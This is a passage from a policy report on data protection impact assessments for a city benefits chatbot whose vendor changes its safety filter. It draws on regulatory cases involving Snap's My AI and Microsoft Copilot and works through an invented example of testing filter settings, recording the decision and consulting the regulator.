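| 19 May 2023 | The ICO formally demands every version of the DPIA; Snap dates its third version the same day |
| 26 May 2023 | Snap hands over its fourth version, dated that day |
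| 6 October 2023 | The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November 2023 | Fifth DPIA |
| December 2023 | A revised warning reaches users' phones |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO closes the case without a penalty |

In its preliminary notice, the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had launched My AI without an adequate DPIA. It proposed to stop Snap using UK residents' data for the chatbot until it had a compliant one. Snap had completed a DPIA before the launch, but it did most of the serious work nine months later, after the ICO threatened an order.

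The provisional faults covered all four required parts of a DPIA. Snap had not clearly described how it used personal data for advertising or how long it kept different kinds of data. It had compared My AI with a search engine without considering whether people tell a chatbot more. It had not assessed the risks of showing advertisements to teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of users not understanding what happened to their data. It also relied on internal policies that it said "virtually eliminated" the risk of someone tracking conversations, without explaining the policies.

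From April to June 2023, Snap kept a daily log of problems with My AI's answers, and the ICO cited this log against the company as evidence that the chatbot was handling data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Snap's DPIAs from the same months did not clearly describe such data. The city could end up in a similar position if its monthly tests showed that a new filter missed more abuse and its DPIA still rated that risk as low. Monitoring without updating the DPIA may be a greater legal risk for the city than it looks, because the test results would show that the city knew about the problem.

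One part of the case concerns a changed safeguard. Snap originally warned people, in a notice shown when they first opened My AI, not to share confidential or sensitive information. The first three DPIAs listed this warning as a measure against risk. Snap then removed it from the notice and left it on a support page, where fewer users were likely to read it. The fourth DPIA mentioned the support page, but Snap never explained the change, although there was evidence that users were sharing sensitive data. The ICO provisionally counted this as a failure to identify measures against the risk.

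This suggests that when a safeguard disappears, the controller has to correct the DPIA's description and also explain either why the remaining measures are adequate or what it has done to replace the lost one. If the vendor removed the city's filter, changing "filter: medium" to "filter: off" would make the city's DPIA accurate but leave the same gap the ICO saw in Snap's.

The comparison is limited because Snap removed the warning itself, so it knew about the change and could have reversed it, whereas the city may learn of a vendor's change late and may be unable to undo it. The finding was also provisional. By the time the ICO made its final decision, Snap had revised the notice, and the ICO did not rule on whether the earlier DPIAs had broken the law.

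All four early DPIAs rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high. On that rating, Article 36 required Snap to consult the ICO before the launch, which it had not done. Snap said its staff had concluded in February that the risk was medium, but had written "high" by mistake and copied the mistake into each new version. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed statement. The ICO noted that this was inconsistent with Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation and found no breach of Article 36.

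Snap had revised its DPIA three times in about three months without anyone noticing that the most important rating was wrong. Teenagers made up about 35.5% of the chatbot's daily users in the weeks before it opened to everyone, so the rating concerned a large share of users. Frequent revision therefore doesn't ensure that ratings are correct. After a filter change, whoever updates the city's DPIA should have to enter each affected rating again and give the reason for it, instead of carrying over the old one.

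### The revised assessment that the ICO accepted

The ICO concluded that Snap's fifth DPIA met the requirements of Article 35. This is the only one of the five cases in which an authority accepted a revised assessment, so the differences between the versions are useful to anyone who has to repair a DPIA.

| Part of the DPIA | First four versions | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Description | General account of how My AI works | Each step that Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, its advertising processor, carry out, for text and for images |
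| People affected | An unspecified number of users | Daily and monthly users worldwide, in the EU and in the UK |
| Necessity and proportionality | Comparison with ordinary search | Whether people share more, and more sensitive, data with a chatbot |
| Risks | One-word ratings without reasons | Seven risks, each with its source, likelihood, severity and reasoning |
| Children | "Compounded" risk, with no measures specific to children in the first two versions | A separate assessment against the 15 principles of the UK's children's code |
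| Measures | Unexplained references to policies | What each measure does, the risk that remains, and the alternatives Snap rejected |

The ICO gave particular weight to the reasoning behind the ratings. In its view, a DPIA must record each measure's effect, including whether it reduces or removes the risk, and the controller may consider cost when choosing among measures. Snap's record of rejected alternatives also counted in its favour because it showed how far the company had thought about the problem.

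For the city, such an entry could take half a page. The risk is that abuse reaches residents who write in the minority language. The old filter missed 12% of harmful test prompts in that language, and the new one misses 30%. Raising the filter by one level would cut this to, say, 14% but also block more harmless questions, so the city adds a phone number to the error message. It rejected staying on the old version because the vendor will retire it in March. A reader could check every part of the entry, and the next person to update it would know which number to replace.

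The ICO accepted Snap's DPIA for My AI because Snap had considered the right questions and written down its reasons. That acceptance does not show that the chatbot was safe for teenagers. The ICO said explicitly that it did not endorse Snap's conclusion that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. It also did not examine whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data or kept it for too long.

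The ICO treated the DPIA as compliant from 22 November, but the revised warning reached iPhones on 18 December and Android phones on 22 December. Article 35 requires a DPIA to describe the measures a controller envisages, so a DPIA can apparently comply with the law weeks before users get the protection it describes. The city should record separately when a DPIA becomes compliant and when users get the protection, and should not lower a risk rating because of a measure that is not yet in place.

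The ICO announced the decision in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), which told companies to deal with the data protection risks of generative AI before bringing products to market. Launching first and writing the proper DPIA only if the regulator asks is risky, at least in Spain, given how the AEPD treated Aena. A company that read only the outcome of the Snap case could still conclude that this is cheaper, because Snap paid no fine and My AI stayed available throughout.

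### What carries over to a changed safeguard

The faults fall into six groups. The last column shows whether an authority decided there was a fault or only suspected one, since the two deserve different weight.

| Fault | Case | What it would look like after a filter change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment in substance | Mobile World Congress 2021 | A form that says "vendor update, no risk" | Finding, upheld by the AEPD |
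| Adequate assessment only after launch | My AI | Testing the new filter once residents have complained | Provisional |
| Conclusion assumed | South Wales Police | Ratings that take for granted that the filter works | Court finding |
| No real test of necessity | Aena | New monitoring justified only as useful | Finding, which Aena disputes |
| No testing in the place of use | South Wales Police | No check of the minority language | Court finding under equality law |
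| Trust in a vendor's claims | South Wales Police | A release note quoted as evidence | Court finding under equality law |

Three of the cases involved face recognition. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that identifies people, so it was hard to argue that the risk was low. The risk is less obvious with a text chatbot, but the ICO applied the same article to My AI, partly because users typed sensitive information into it. Residents who ask about benefits will do this at least as often, since they can hardly explain why they need disability support without mentioning their health. The difference in biometrics therefore matters when using these cases to decide whether the city needs a DPIA, but much less when using them to judge whether a DPIA is adequate.

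A bigger difference is that the police, Snap and Aena cases concerned new systems, where the question was whether the organisation had considered the consequences before it started. The GSMA's systems were not entirely new, since its DPIA for face recognition revised a project from 2019 and it had already required identity documents in 2021. But the AEPD fined it for an empty assessment and for collecting too much data, not for failing to reassess a change. None of the decisions settles how large a change must be before a controller has to review its DPIA, or how quickly it must act. The city therefore has to rely on the wording of Article 35(11), rather than on Aena or Bridges, to show that a rise in missed abuse from 7% to 13% requires a new assessment.

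The cases do support a more modest claim, that a DPIA must rest on facts the controller has made a reasonable effort to check. In the first Bridges judgment, in a passage the ICO quoted in its Snap decision, the High Court said that a controller must exercise reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry, and that it fails if it works "on a footing that is demonstrably false" or in a clearly inadequate way. A DPIA that still relies on a filter the vendor removed a year ago rests on a false footing. Whether the city would be at fault should then depend on its enquiries. If it read the vendor's notices and ran its fixed prompts every month but still missed the change, it could argue that it had acted reasonably. That argument would be hard to make if it had done neither.

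The AEPD reportedly refused to split Aena's programme into separate operations. This suggests that a city can't avoid a review by treating each of six small updates as a new and minor matter. It also suggests that an update that doesn't change a chatbot's purpose normally continues the same processing, so the city need only review its existing DPIA rather than write a new one each time.

The absence of an incident is a poor defence. The AEPD fined Aena and the GSMA even though both stressed that no data had leaked, because the duty is to assess the risk beforehand. Similarly, a lack of complaints since the filter changed doesn't prove that a city needs no review, particularly as residents can't see what the filter used to block.

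The size of the fines is a poor guide to what a city risks. In Spain, public administrations that break data protection law receive a declaration of infringement instead of a fine, according to the AEPD's annual report, which lists several town councils as examples. Aena is largely state-owned, but it was fined because it is a company. An order to stop using a system would probably be more serious for a city. The AEPD suspended Aena's system, and the ICO proposed to suspend My AI. A similar order against a benefits chatbot would hurt the residents who depend on it.

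Regulators also move more slowly than vendors. The AEPD's sanction procedures that ended in 2025 took an average of 551 days from when the agency accepted the complaint. In that time the vendor may have replaced the city's model and filter several times, and the regulator will want to know what was running on a particular day. Snap had to produce every version of its DPIA, and PPC Land reports that the documents Aena submitted differed from those it had used while the system was running. The city should therefore keep every superseded version of its DPIA unaltered, along with its test results.

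## How far a deployer can rely on the vendor

South Wales Police lost in court partly because it had not taken reasonable steps to check its vendor's software for bias. Yet no city can check everything a vendor says about a filter. The argument for relying on the vendor's own assessment of a change assumes that the vendor knows the safeguard best, that its test results apply to the city's chatbot, and that the city couldn't check them anyway.

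### Three reasons to trust the vendor's assessment

**The vendor knows the safeguard best.** It chose the filter's training examples, set its thresholds, and can see how people try to get past it across thousands of customers. A city with 2,000 test prompts might never come across an attack that the vendor blocks every day. If the two disagree about whether a new jailbreak works, the vendor is probably right.

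But the vendor knows much less about the organisation using the filter. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), a template for public bodies, tells customers to adapt the text because a DPIA assesses their "specific use" of the service. Some of the risk comes from the customer's files. The IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, warns that many municipalities store outdated information, which Microsoft's Copilot may use in answers about people. Microsoft can't know which files are out of date, or whether a resident whose question the filter blocks can phone a caseworker instead.

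The vendor's test results should largely apply to a deployer, because a filter should score the same text in much the same way whichever customer sends it. If the vendor tests a million messages and finds that the new filter misses twice as many threats in German, the city has little reason to think its German-speaking residents are an exception. The results apply less well if the city's languages, handbook or instructions differ from the test conditions. Outsiders also can't match a published evaluation to the model they receive, and sometimes customers don't get the results at all. Microsoft maintained that Copilot's answers were becoming more reliable but, according to the IBD, did not show organisations its measurements.

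Vendors also have reasons to describe a change favourably, since they earn more when customers adopt new products, while the harm from a bad answer about emergency housing falls mostly on the resident. They also have reason to be honest, because a company that misled public bodies about a filter could lose large contracts. The city should therefore check most carefully where the vendor has least to lose, such as over-blocking in a language that few of its customers use.

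The city can't inspect the filter's training data or see how long the vendor keeps a flagged conversation. Its data protection officer is unlikely to do better than specialists, who also struggle to get this kind of information. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) reports that SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, tried to find out what data Copilot collects about its users and called Microsoft's information "incomplete and incomprehensible".

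A deployer cannot check what happens to data inside the vendor's systems, but it can measure a filter's effects from outside with a paired test. If a serious risk is impossible to check, that counts against using the product.

The city's legal responsibility also limits how far it can rely on the vendor. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) covers controllers that depend on processors and their sub-processors. According to IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains*, the controller must check, whatever the risk, that every company in the chain can meet its GDPR obligations, but the risk affects how thorough the check must be. BDK Advokati's *EDPB Opinion 22/2024* adds that the controller must repeat these checks regularly.

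The opinion concerns data protection guarantees, so applying it to a filter's error rate is an inference. If that inference is right, the city could accept the vendor's word about a filter for swearing but would need its own evidence about one that stops the chatbot from revealing addresses. The AI Act lets a deployer rely on a provider's impact assessment in similar cases, but this doesn't remove the GDPR duty.

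### The cost of assessing everything separately

If every deployer assessed every change, most would repeat each other's work. Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a Danish government agency's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Copilot, runs to 245 pages. The agency issued this second version 12 weeks after the first. The ICO's *Microsoft CoPilot 365* (2024), the UK regulator's draft DPIA for its own staff, has 169 pages, and SURF's first DPIA of the same product had 213, according to Computable. These organisations use Copilot for different work, but each had to describe the same software.

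The invented city that screens 100 vendor notices a year, tests 10 changes and carries out 2 reviews spends 185 hours on this work. If 300 cities used the same chatbot, they would spend 55,500 hours in total, including 7,500 reading the same notices. One shared team could read them in 25 hours. Each city would still have to judge what a change meant for its own residents, but it would start from a better description of the change.

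Separate assessment also puts the burden on those with the least information. A charity with three employees whose chatbot gives debt advice might have to work out what a filter change means from two lines in a release note, although the vendor has the full test results. Dutch schools have a similar problem. SLBdiensten's survey *Onderzoek security- en governanceoplossingen en AI* (2026) found that limited staff capacity and complexity held schools back more than technology did, and that they wanted clear assessments.

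It can seem fairer to place the duty to assess changes on vendors, as UK and EU laws place it on platforms. A vendor could run one paired test, publish the results by language, and keep the old filter available while customers decide. The vendor would also bear more of the cost of changing its product, which might discourage careless updates.

This is a strong argument for making vendors measure and disclose the effects of their changes, but a weaker one for relieving deployers of the final decision, because the vendor doesn't know how much harm a blocked question does to the person who asked it. The GDPR makes the controller responsible in any case, even if it has only three employees. A small organisation can reduce the work by using the chatbot only for tasks where a filter failure would do little harm. For example, the charity could have its chatbot explain common terms and opening hours,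 and refer questions about a person's own debts to an adviser.

### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

Shared assessment is a middle course, in which one well-resourced body examines the product and each organisation assesses the risks specific to its own use. Two large Dutch buyers tried this with Microsoft 365 Copilot. SURF acted for universities and research institutes, and SLM Rijk, a justice ministry team that manages the state's dealings with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, acted for government.

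In December 2024 the assessors reported four high risks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. SLM Rijk's memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR, although small, controlled pilots could continue. Microsoft had not yet made concrete commitments to reduce the risks. SLM had also started to assess Copilot's effects on other fundamental rights, although the AI Act did not require this assessment. It paused that work because the Dutch method was poorly suited to general-purpose AI.

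Microsoft then made a series of promises with a deadline of 4 April 2025, in a letter that Belghmidi published in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Its promise on storing diagnostic data was specific, but it promised only to "investigate options" to help controllers assess how filters affect personal data.

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft did or promised | Rating in September 2025 |
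|---|---|---|
| Users can't get a complete, understandable copy of the data about their use of Copilot | A reading guide and an explanation of empty fields | Low |
| Copilot generates wrong or incomplete personal data, and Microsoft doesn't explain its filtering well enough | Changes to the interface that encourage users to check answers | Medium |
| Microsoft doesn't explain what data it collects about use | More detailed documentation | Low |
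| Long storage makes it possible to identify people from coded data | A limit of 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Medium |

Under the old terms, Microsoft could keep diagnostic data for as long as the user remained a customer, plus 180 days. The IBD calculated that this could exceed ten years for a long-serving employee. De Ranitz reports in *Microsoft Update* that Microsoft said its changes would benefit all its commercial customers, so organisations outside SURF could gain too. The changes are unusually direct evidence that a DPIA can alter a vendor's behaviour, though they don't show that anyone suffered less harm.

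The letter also shows a weakness of negotiating with a vendor while assessing its product. In return for its commitments, Microsoft expected SLM to amend the DPIA to say that its concerns had been addressed. An assessor has to remain free to conclude that a remedy failed. SURF's assessors evidently kept that freedom, since they kept two of the risks at medium.

By then Microsoft had also added the Workplace Harms filter, a safeguard meant to stop Copilot from judging employees from their workplace messages. Microsoft says it introduced the filter in dialogue with works councils, according to Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026). The aim is reasonable, but such a filter could also block legitimate questions. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that Microsoft had published only four sentences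 about the filter's purpose. *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), by Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the new assessment, says the risks were rated medium partly because information was lacking and there was no option to disable or adjust the filters.

A single university might never have noticed the new filter, or might have assumed that an extra safeguard could only reduce risk. Part of the finding is now out of date, however. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Content Safety Controls for IT Admins*, a page on the private website A Guide to Cloud, lists an adjustable setting for paid Copilot's harmful-content filter, which is separate from the Workplace Harms filter.

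The update rated nine risks as low, but only if institutions took the recommended measures, such as writing a policy on generative AI, monitoring the quality of work done with Copilot, and blocking Copilot's access to Microsoft's Bing search engine. Blocking Bing stops Microsoft from using some data for its own commercial purposes, but the IBD warns that it also makes answers less accurate. An institution that copied the low ratings without taking the measures would understate its risks.

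Local advisers also have to adapt the shared advice. The first DPIA recommended not using Copilot until Microsoft had acted. The IBD narrowed this for municipalities, advising them only against using Copilot to process personal data, because some uses, such as drafting a notice about a local event, carried little or no risk.

Shared assessments can be too slow to catch filter changes. SURF planned to reassess after six months, but Microsoft's account of the next reassessment is dated 27 May 2026, more than eight months after the update. The advice was unchanged, and the same two risks remained medium. A vendor could change a filter several times in that period, so a shared team would also need to run the same prompts every month and warn its members if the results change.

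SURF's update covered only paid education licences, which Microsoft doesn't sell to under-18s, so it provides little evidence about a public chatbot that teenagers can use. Some of Microsoft's planned improvements are also confidential, so institutions have to trust the assessors' judgement of them.

New Zealand's Public Service Commission's *M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) relies on an existing assessment of Microsoft 365 and examines only whether Copilot materially alters the risks identified there or adds new ones. A city could treat a filter change similarly, by citing a shared assessment for the general description and writing a few pages about what changed. The city would first have to check that the shared assessment covered the version it had been using.

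### The European Commission's contract with Microsoft

Public bodies can share a contract as well as an assessment. The European Commission negotiates a contract with Microsoft that other EU institutions also use. In March 2024, after an investigation that began in May 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor decided that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the data protection law that applies to EU institutions.

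According to the EDPS's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), the Commission's contract with Microsoft did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission had also failed to establish what data would go to which recipients outside the EU. The EDPS held the Commission responsible as controller, including for processing that others carried out on its behalf. It ordered the Commission to stop, from 9 December 2024, data flows to Microsoft and its sub-processors in countries whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. heise online's *Microsoft 365* reports that the Commission and Microsoft each challenged the decision in court.

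The EDPS closed the case in July 2025, sixteen months after the decision. Wiewiórowski (2025), the head of the authority, wrote in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* that the Commission was "now in control of what happens" in its use of the service. The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and had taken measures to keep them specified even if Microsoft changed how its services operate.

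This case concerned data flows rather than filters, but the principle could help the city. The city's contract could set a requirement that still applies after any update, for example that the vendor may not store residents' questions for more than 30 days. The city would then not have to foresee every technical change that might affect storage.

The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025) states that closing the case did not confirm the Commission's compliance with rules outside the investigation. The Commission offered the improved terms to the other institutions, but the EDPS still told them to carry out similar assessments of their own. A contract with a vendor also can't override the laws that bind the vendor elsewhere. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* criticised the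 closure because Microsoft executives had said under oath, weeks earlier, that they could not guarantee European data against access by the US government.

### What the law already requires from vendors

Article 28 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of meeting the law's requirements. A processor also needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in a sub-processor. If that authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller before adding or replacing a sub-processor, so that the controller has a chance to object.

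SEQ Legal points out that the article doesn't explain what this opportunity to object involves. An objection might stop the change for that customer, or only let the customer leave. Mondaq's *Latest EDPB Opinion* reports that the EDPB leaves the final decision to the controller, but a city whose only alternative is to shut down its chatbot has little choice.

Vendors can usually treat a customer's silence as consent to a change. When Anthropic became a sub-processor for Copilot in January 2026, customers typically had 30 days to object before Microsoft could treat the change as accepted, according to *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026), a consultant's blog post. The consultant estimates that updating an existing data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for such a change takes half a day to a full day.

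The duty to announce sub-processors covers changes in who handles the data. If the same vendor loosens a filter on its own servers, Article 28(2) doesn't require it to tell the city. Other parts of the article may help. Perkins Coie's *GDPR Article 28 Checklist* includes a clause requiring security measures appropriate to the risk. A filter that stops the chatbot from leaking case files could count as one of these measures, but a filter for insults probably couldn't. Article 28(3) also obliges the processor to help the controller with its DPIA. The city can cite this duty when it asks for a new filter's test results.

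Article 53 of the AI Act also requires vendors of general-purpose models to provide up-to-date documentation of a model's capabilities and limitations to companies and public bodies that build AI systems on it. The documentation must cover the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policies and how it interacts with other software. Vendors of some open-source models are exempt.

The city can use this right if it launched the benefits chatbot under its own name. If it bought a finished chatbot, the documentation goes to the company that built the chatbot, and the city has to ask that company for a copy. The duty concerns the model, so it may not cover a filter the vendor sells separately.

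A vendor's duty to keep documentation up to date does not require it to warn customers before a change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes measures on documentation and on reporting updates, but Abraham and Bucknall note that such frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining those terms.

### What a contract can add

The city therefore has to negotiate most of its protection against filter changes. The periods below are illustrative.

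| Term | What the city could ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days' warning of changes to models, filters and defaults, sent to the data protection officer as well as IT | Urgent security fixes need an exception |
| Staying on a version | The old model and filter for 90 days after the new ones appear | The vendor will eventually retire them |
| Change log | Dated entries that name the model and filter versions | The log misses changes the vendor doesn't recognise as relevant |
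| Test access | Both versions at once, and written permission to test them | Testing takes staff time |
| Rollback | A return to the old version within a day if the new one fails agreed tests | The old version may have a security flaw |
| Exit | Cancellation without penalty, and the city's records in a usable format | Residents need another service in the meantime |

Two vendors' standard documentation shows why the city should name a fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall quote Anthropic as saying that its aliases point to a recommended version and "update over time". They also quote Google's cloud service, whose self-updating Gemini aliases always point to the newest stable version. Google's wording makes it clearer which model the customer will get, because Anthropic decides which version to recommend. A city that used either alias would accept future models before anyone could test them.

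A small buyer is unlikely to get all six terms. Notice and temporary access to both versions are the most valuable, because together they let the city run a paired test before residents see the change. A right to roll back is much less useful if the city has no evidence that the new version is worse. The 30-day period for sub-processors suggests that vendors can give advance notice when the law requires it, so it is reasonable to ask for notice of filter changes.

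If the vendor refuses to negotiate, the city may have more success with the contractor that built its chatbot. The contract could require the contractor to use a fixed version, forward every vendor notice within two working days, and get the city's approval before moving to a new model. These terms wouldn't stop the vendor from changing the filter, but they would keep the contractor from adding unannounced changes of its own.

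The right to leave is useful only if the city has an alternative. SURF is building one, EduGenAI, which gives education organisations access to commercial models and to open models in SURF's own data centre. An organisation that hosts its own model decides when to replace it, but also has to supply and test the filters. In its *New DPIA on EduGenAI*, Privacy Company identified high risks in that service too, but considered that SURF and its partners could reduce them all if they met their goals and the education organisations helped test the measures.

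## Assessing one change from notice to decision

Advance notice and access to the old version help only if the city uses the time to reach a decision. Suppose the vendor writes on 12 January that it has retrained its filter and that the next version will block less at the default level. The city can test the new version at once, and the vendor will retire the old one on 31 March. The city's DPIA rates the risk of abuse reaching residents as low, mainly because of the old filter. These events and figures are invented and build on the city's earlier paired test.

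### From the notice to the people affected

The head of benefits is responsible for the case from the start and logs the vendor's notice, both version names, the retirement date and the city's current setting, which is still the vendor's default.

The city then sorts the notice by the worst harm the change could plausibly do, because nobody knows yet how likely that harm is. A looser filter for swearing might need only the log entry. This filter also stops threats, and it sometimes blocks people asking for help with violence, so the change gets a full review. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of an international standard, describes this kind of sorting, using a brief assessment to decide whether a system needs a full one. The draft lists a change in a system's performance as a reason to reassess, and recommends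 doing this before implementing the change. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary of the published standard, also lists significant changes as a reason to assess.

For a deployer, that means finishing its assessment before it switches to the new version, which is often difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops held by NIST, the US standards institute, where participants said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before using them. The city has 78 days, which is generous.

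Staff next describe what has changed. The filter now scores text differently and blocks less by default, while the model, the city's instructions and the data it collects stay the same. The contractor should not edit the instructions until the tests are over, because otherwise nobody could tell which change had caused a difference. Badagi and colleagues recommend testing a new model with the existing prompts before editing them, and the same reasoning applies to a filter.

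The list of people affected should be more specific than "residents". It should include people who write in the minority language, teenagers, and people fleeing violence, who can suffer from both kinds of error. It should also include people who never use the chatbot, such as a woman whose former partner is asking it questions.

The city then consults people who know these groups. Caseworkers report that residents often phone after the chatbot has blocked them. A local women's shelter suggests keeping any mention of violence out of the error message, because some women share a phone with the person they fear. It also suggests removing the shelters' addresses from the benefits handbook, so that the chatbot can't reveal them even if the filter fails. No prompt test would have produced either suggestion. Two speakers of the minority language check that the test prompts sound natural, and the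 data protection officer reviews the draft.

### Six options compared

The city has tested the new filter at two levels. The setting one level above the new default corresponds to the old threshold. The table is based on the earlier estimate of 50,000 conversations a month, 100 of them harmful, and on two assumptions. The first is that a quarter of the harmful conversations and a quarter of the harmless ones are in the minority language. The second is that, at any level, the filter wrongly blocks harmless messages at the same rate in every language.

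| Option | Harmful conversations missed per month, minority language | Harmful conversations missed per month, other languages | Harmless conversations blocked per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the new default | 7.5 | 5.5 | 750 |
| Keep the old threshold for everyone | 3.5 | 4 | 2,245 |
| Set the stricter level for the minority language only | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1,125 |
| Stay on the old version until 31 March | 3 | 4 | 2,495 |
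| Suspend the chatbot | 0 | 0 | All 49,900 lose the service |

The sixth option, handing blocked residents over to staff, can be combined with any filter setting. It doesn't change the number of missed conversations, but it makes each wrong block less harmful.

NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, lists four responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The city would accept the risk by taking the new default, mitigate it by choosing a stricter level, or avoid it by suspending the chatbot. Transferring the risk, for instance through insurance, might protect the city's budget but would not help a resident whom the chatbot had harmed.

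Suspension would be excessive. If a fifth of the conversations became ten-minute phone calls, staff would need about 1,670 extra hours a month, the work of roughly 11 full-time employees. Staying on the old version protects minority-language speakers best, but only until 31 March. The new default misses 30% of harmful prompts in the minority language, twice the 15% limit that the city set for every language before testing.

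That leaves the stricter level, either for all languages or for the minority language alone. Compared with the new default, using it for the minority language alone would stop 4 more harmful conversations a month and block 375 more harmless ones, or about 94 for each harmful one stopped. Extending it to the other languages would stop only another 1.5 harmful conversations a month and block another 1,120 harmless ones, or about 750 for each harmful one stopped.

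The city therefore doesn't need an exact severity score for each error. It should use the stricter level for the minority language alone if it considers one missed harmful conversation worse than 94 wrong blocks but not as bad as 750. That range seems reasonable for this chatbot. Most people the filter blocks can rephrase or phone, so 94 wrong blocks probably do less harm than one answer that helps a violent man. But with 750 wrong blocks, a few people would probably miss a deadline or give up on emergency housing.

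The best choice is the stricter level for the minority language, combined with a hand-off to staff. The error message would give a general phone number, with an interpreter available. If one blocked resident in ten called for ten minutes, the calls would take about 20 hours a month. The city should test the phone line as well as the filter, including at night. Under the 2025 AI security standard from ETSI, the European standards body, organisations that rely on human oversight to control risk must verify and maintain the technical measures that support it, and an unanswered phone line wouldn't meet that requirement.

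The filter would wrongly block minority-language speakers three times as often as everyone else (4.5% of the time compared with 1.5%). Using the old threshold for everyone would remove this difference only by wrongly blocking other residents more often. It would not change the number of wrong blocks or missed threats for minority-language speakers. The unequal setting is therefore easier to defend than it looks, but the city should ask its lawyers to check it against equality law and press the vendor for a filter that works equally well in both languages.

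### What would reverse the choice

The most important guess is the share of conversations that are harmful. If it were 1% instead of 0.2%, extending the old, stricter threshold to everyone would block only about 150 harmless conversations for each harmful one it stopped, and might be the better choice. A caseworker could check the guess by reading a random sample of conversations with personal details removed.

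The result for the minority language is also uncertain. At the stricter level, the filter missed 14 of 100 harmful prompts, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 22%. If a larger test put the rate clearly above 15%, the city should stay on the old version while it can and look for an additional filter. If the city found none by 31 March, it should send minority-language speakers to the staffed line instead of the chatbot.

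The choice also depends on software that identifies each message's language and applies the right level. If it misidentified more than about 6% of harmful minority-language messages as being in another language, the looser level would push the miss rate above 15%. The software should therefore apply the stricter level whenever the language is uncertain, for instance when a resident mixes languages.

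Evidence about the phone line could change the decision either way. If nearly everyone who needed help got through, wrong blocks would matter less and the city could accept a stricter filter for all residents. If people fleeing violence gave up when they saw the error message, the city would have to improve the hand-off quickly or reconsider the stricter level.

### When to consult the regulator

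Article 36 of the GDPR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a controller to consult its data protection authority before processing if the DPIA indicates a "high risk in the absence of measures" to mitigate it. The Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* explains that in practice a controller must consult if high risks remain despite its safeguards. Greece's data protection authority, the HDPA, likewise applies the article to high risks that the controller can't adequately mitigate. Both interpretations are narrower than the literal one, which might cover most DPIAs because the law requires a DPIA only where high risk is likely.

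With the recommended measures, the city could reasonably rate the remaining risk as medium. The chatbot has no access to case files, the handbook no longer contains shelter addresses, and people whom the filter blocks can reach staff. The filter would still miss about nine harmful conversations a month, so the city has to explain the rating.

Suppose instead that the chatbot could read case files, the vendor allowed only the new default, and tests showed that the filter sometimes let the chatbot reveal where someone lived. If the city couldn't fix this, the risk would remain high even if such answers were rare. The city would then have to consult the authority before switching, or not switch at all. Applying Article 36 to a filter change is an inference, but a strong one when the filter protects personal data.

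The Irish regulator asks for the DPIA, the responsibilities of everyone involved, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, and the data protection officer's contact details. The HDPA also asks for a detailed description of the remaining high risks and their possible consequences. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply, and can take six more in complex cases. If the city applied on 2 February, the eight weeks would end on 30 March, one day before the old version became unavailable. An extension would move the deadline to 11 May, so the city would need either more time from the vendor or a plan for running the service without the chatbot.

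The Data Protection Commission has committed to replying by the deadline if the plan appears to break the law or doesn't address the risks adequately, but the city shouldn't treat silence as approval. The Commission may also use its investigative and enforcement powers. If the vendor has already made the change, the safest course is to return to the old version or suspend the affected function before consulting the Commission.

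### The finished record

The EDPB lists four possible conclusions to a DPIA: abandon the processing, consult the authority, proceed as planned, or proceed on conditions. The city chooses to proceed on conditions, so it has to state them. A responsible official also has to formally approve the DPIA. The record of this change can fit on one page.

| Entry | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Change | Vendor's notice of 12 January: retrained filter, looser default, old version retires on 31 March |
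| Why it matters | The DPIA relied on the old filter |
| People most at risk | Minority-language speakers, teenagers, people fleeing violence |
| Harmful prompts missed | Minority language: 12% before, 30% at the new default, 14% at the stricter level. Other languages: 5.3% before, 7.3% now |
| Not tested | Harm that builds up over several messages |
| Advice | Data protection officer agrees, if the city repeats the test every month. Shelter's two suggestions adopted |
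| Decision, 2 February | Proceed on conditions: stricter level for the minority language, staffed phone line, no shelter addresses in the handbook |
| Main alternative rejected | Old threshold for everyone: about 1,120 more wrong blocks a month to stop 1.5 more harmful conversations |
| Remaining risk | Medium, so no consultation under Article 36 |
| Owner | Head of benefits, or the deputy when absent |
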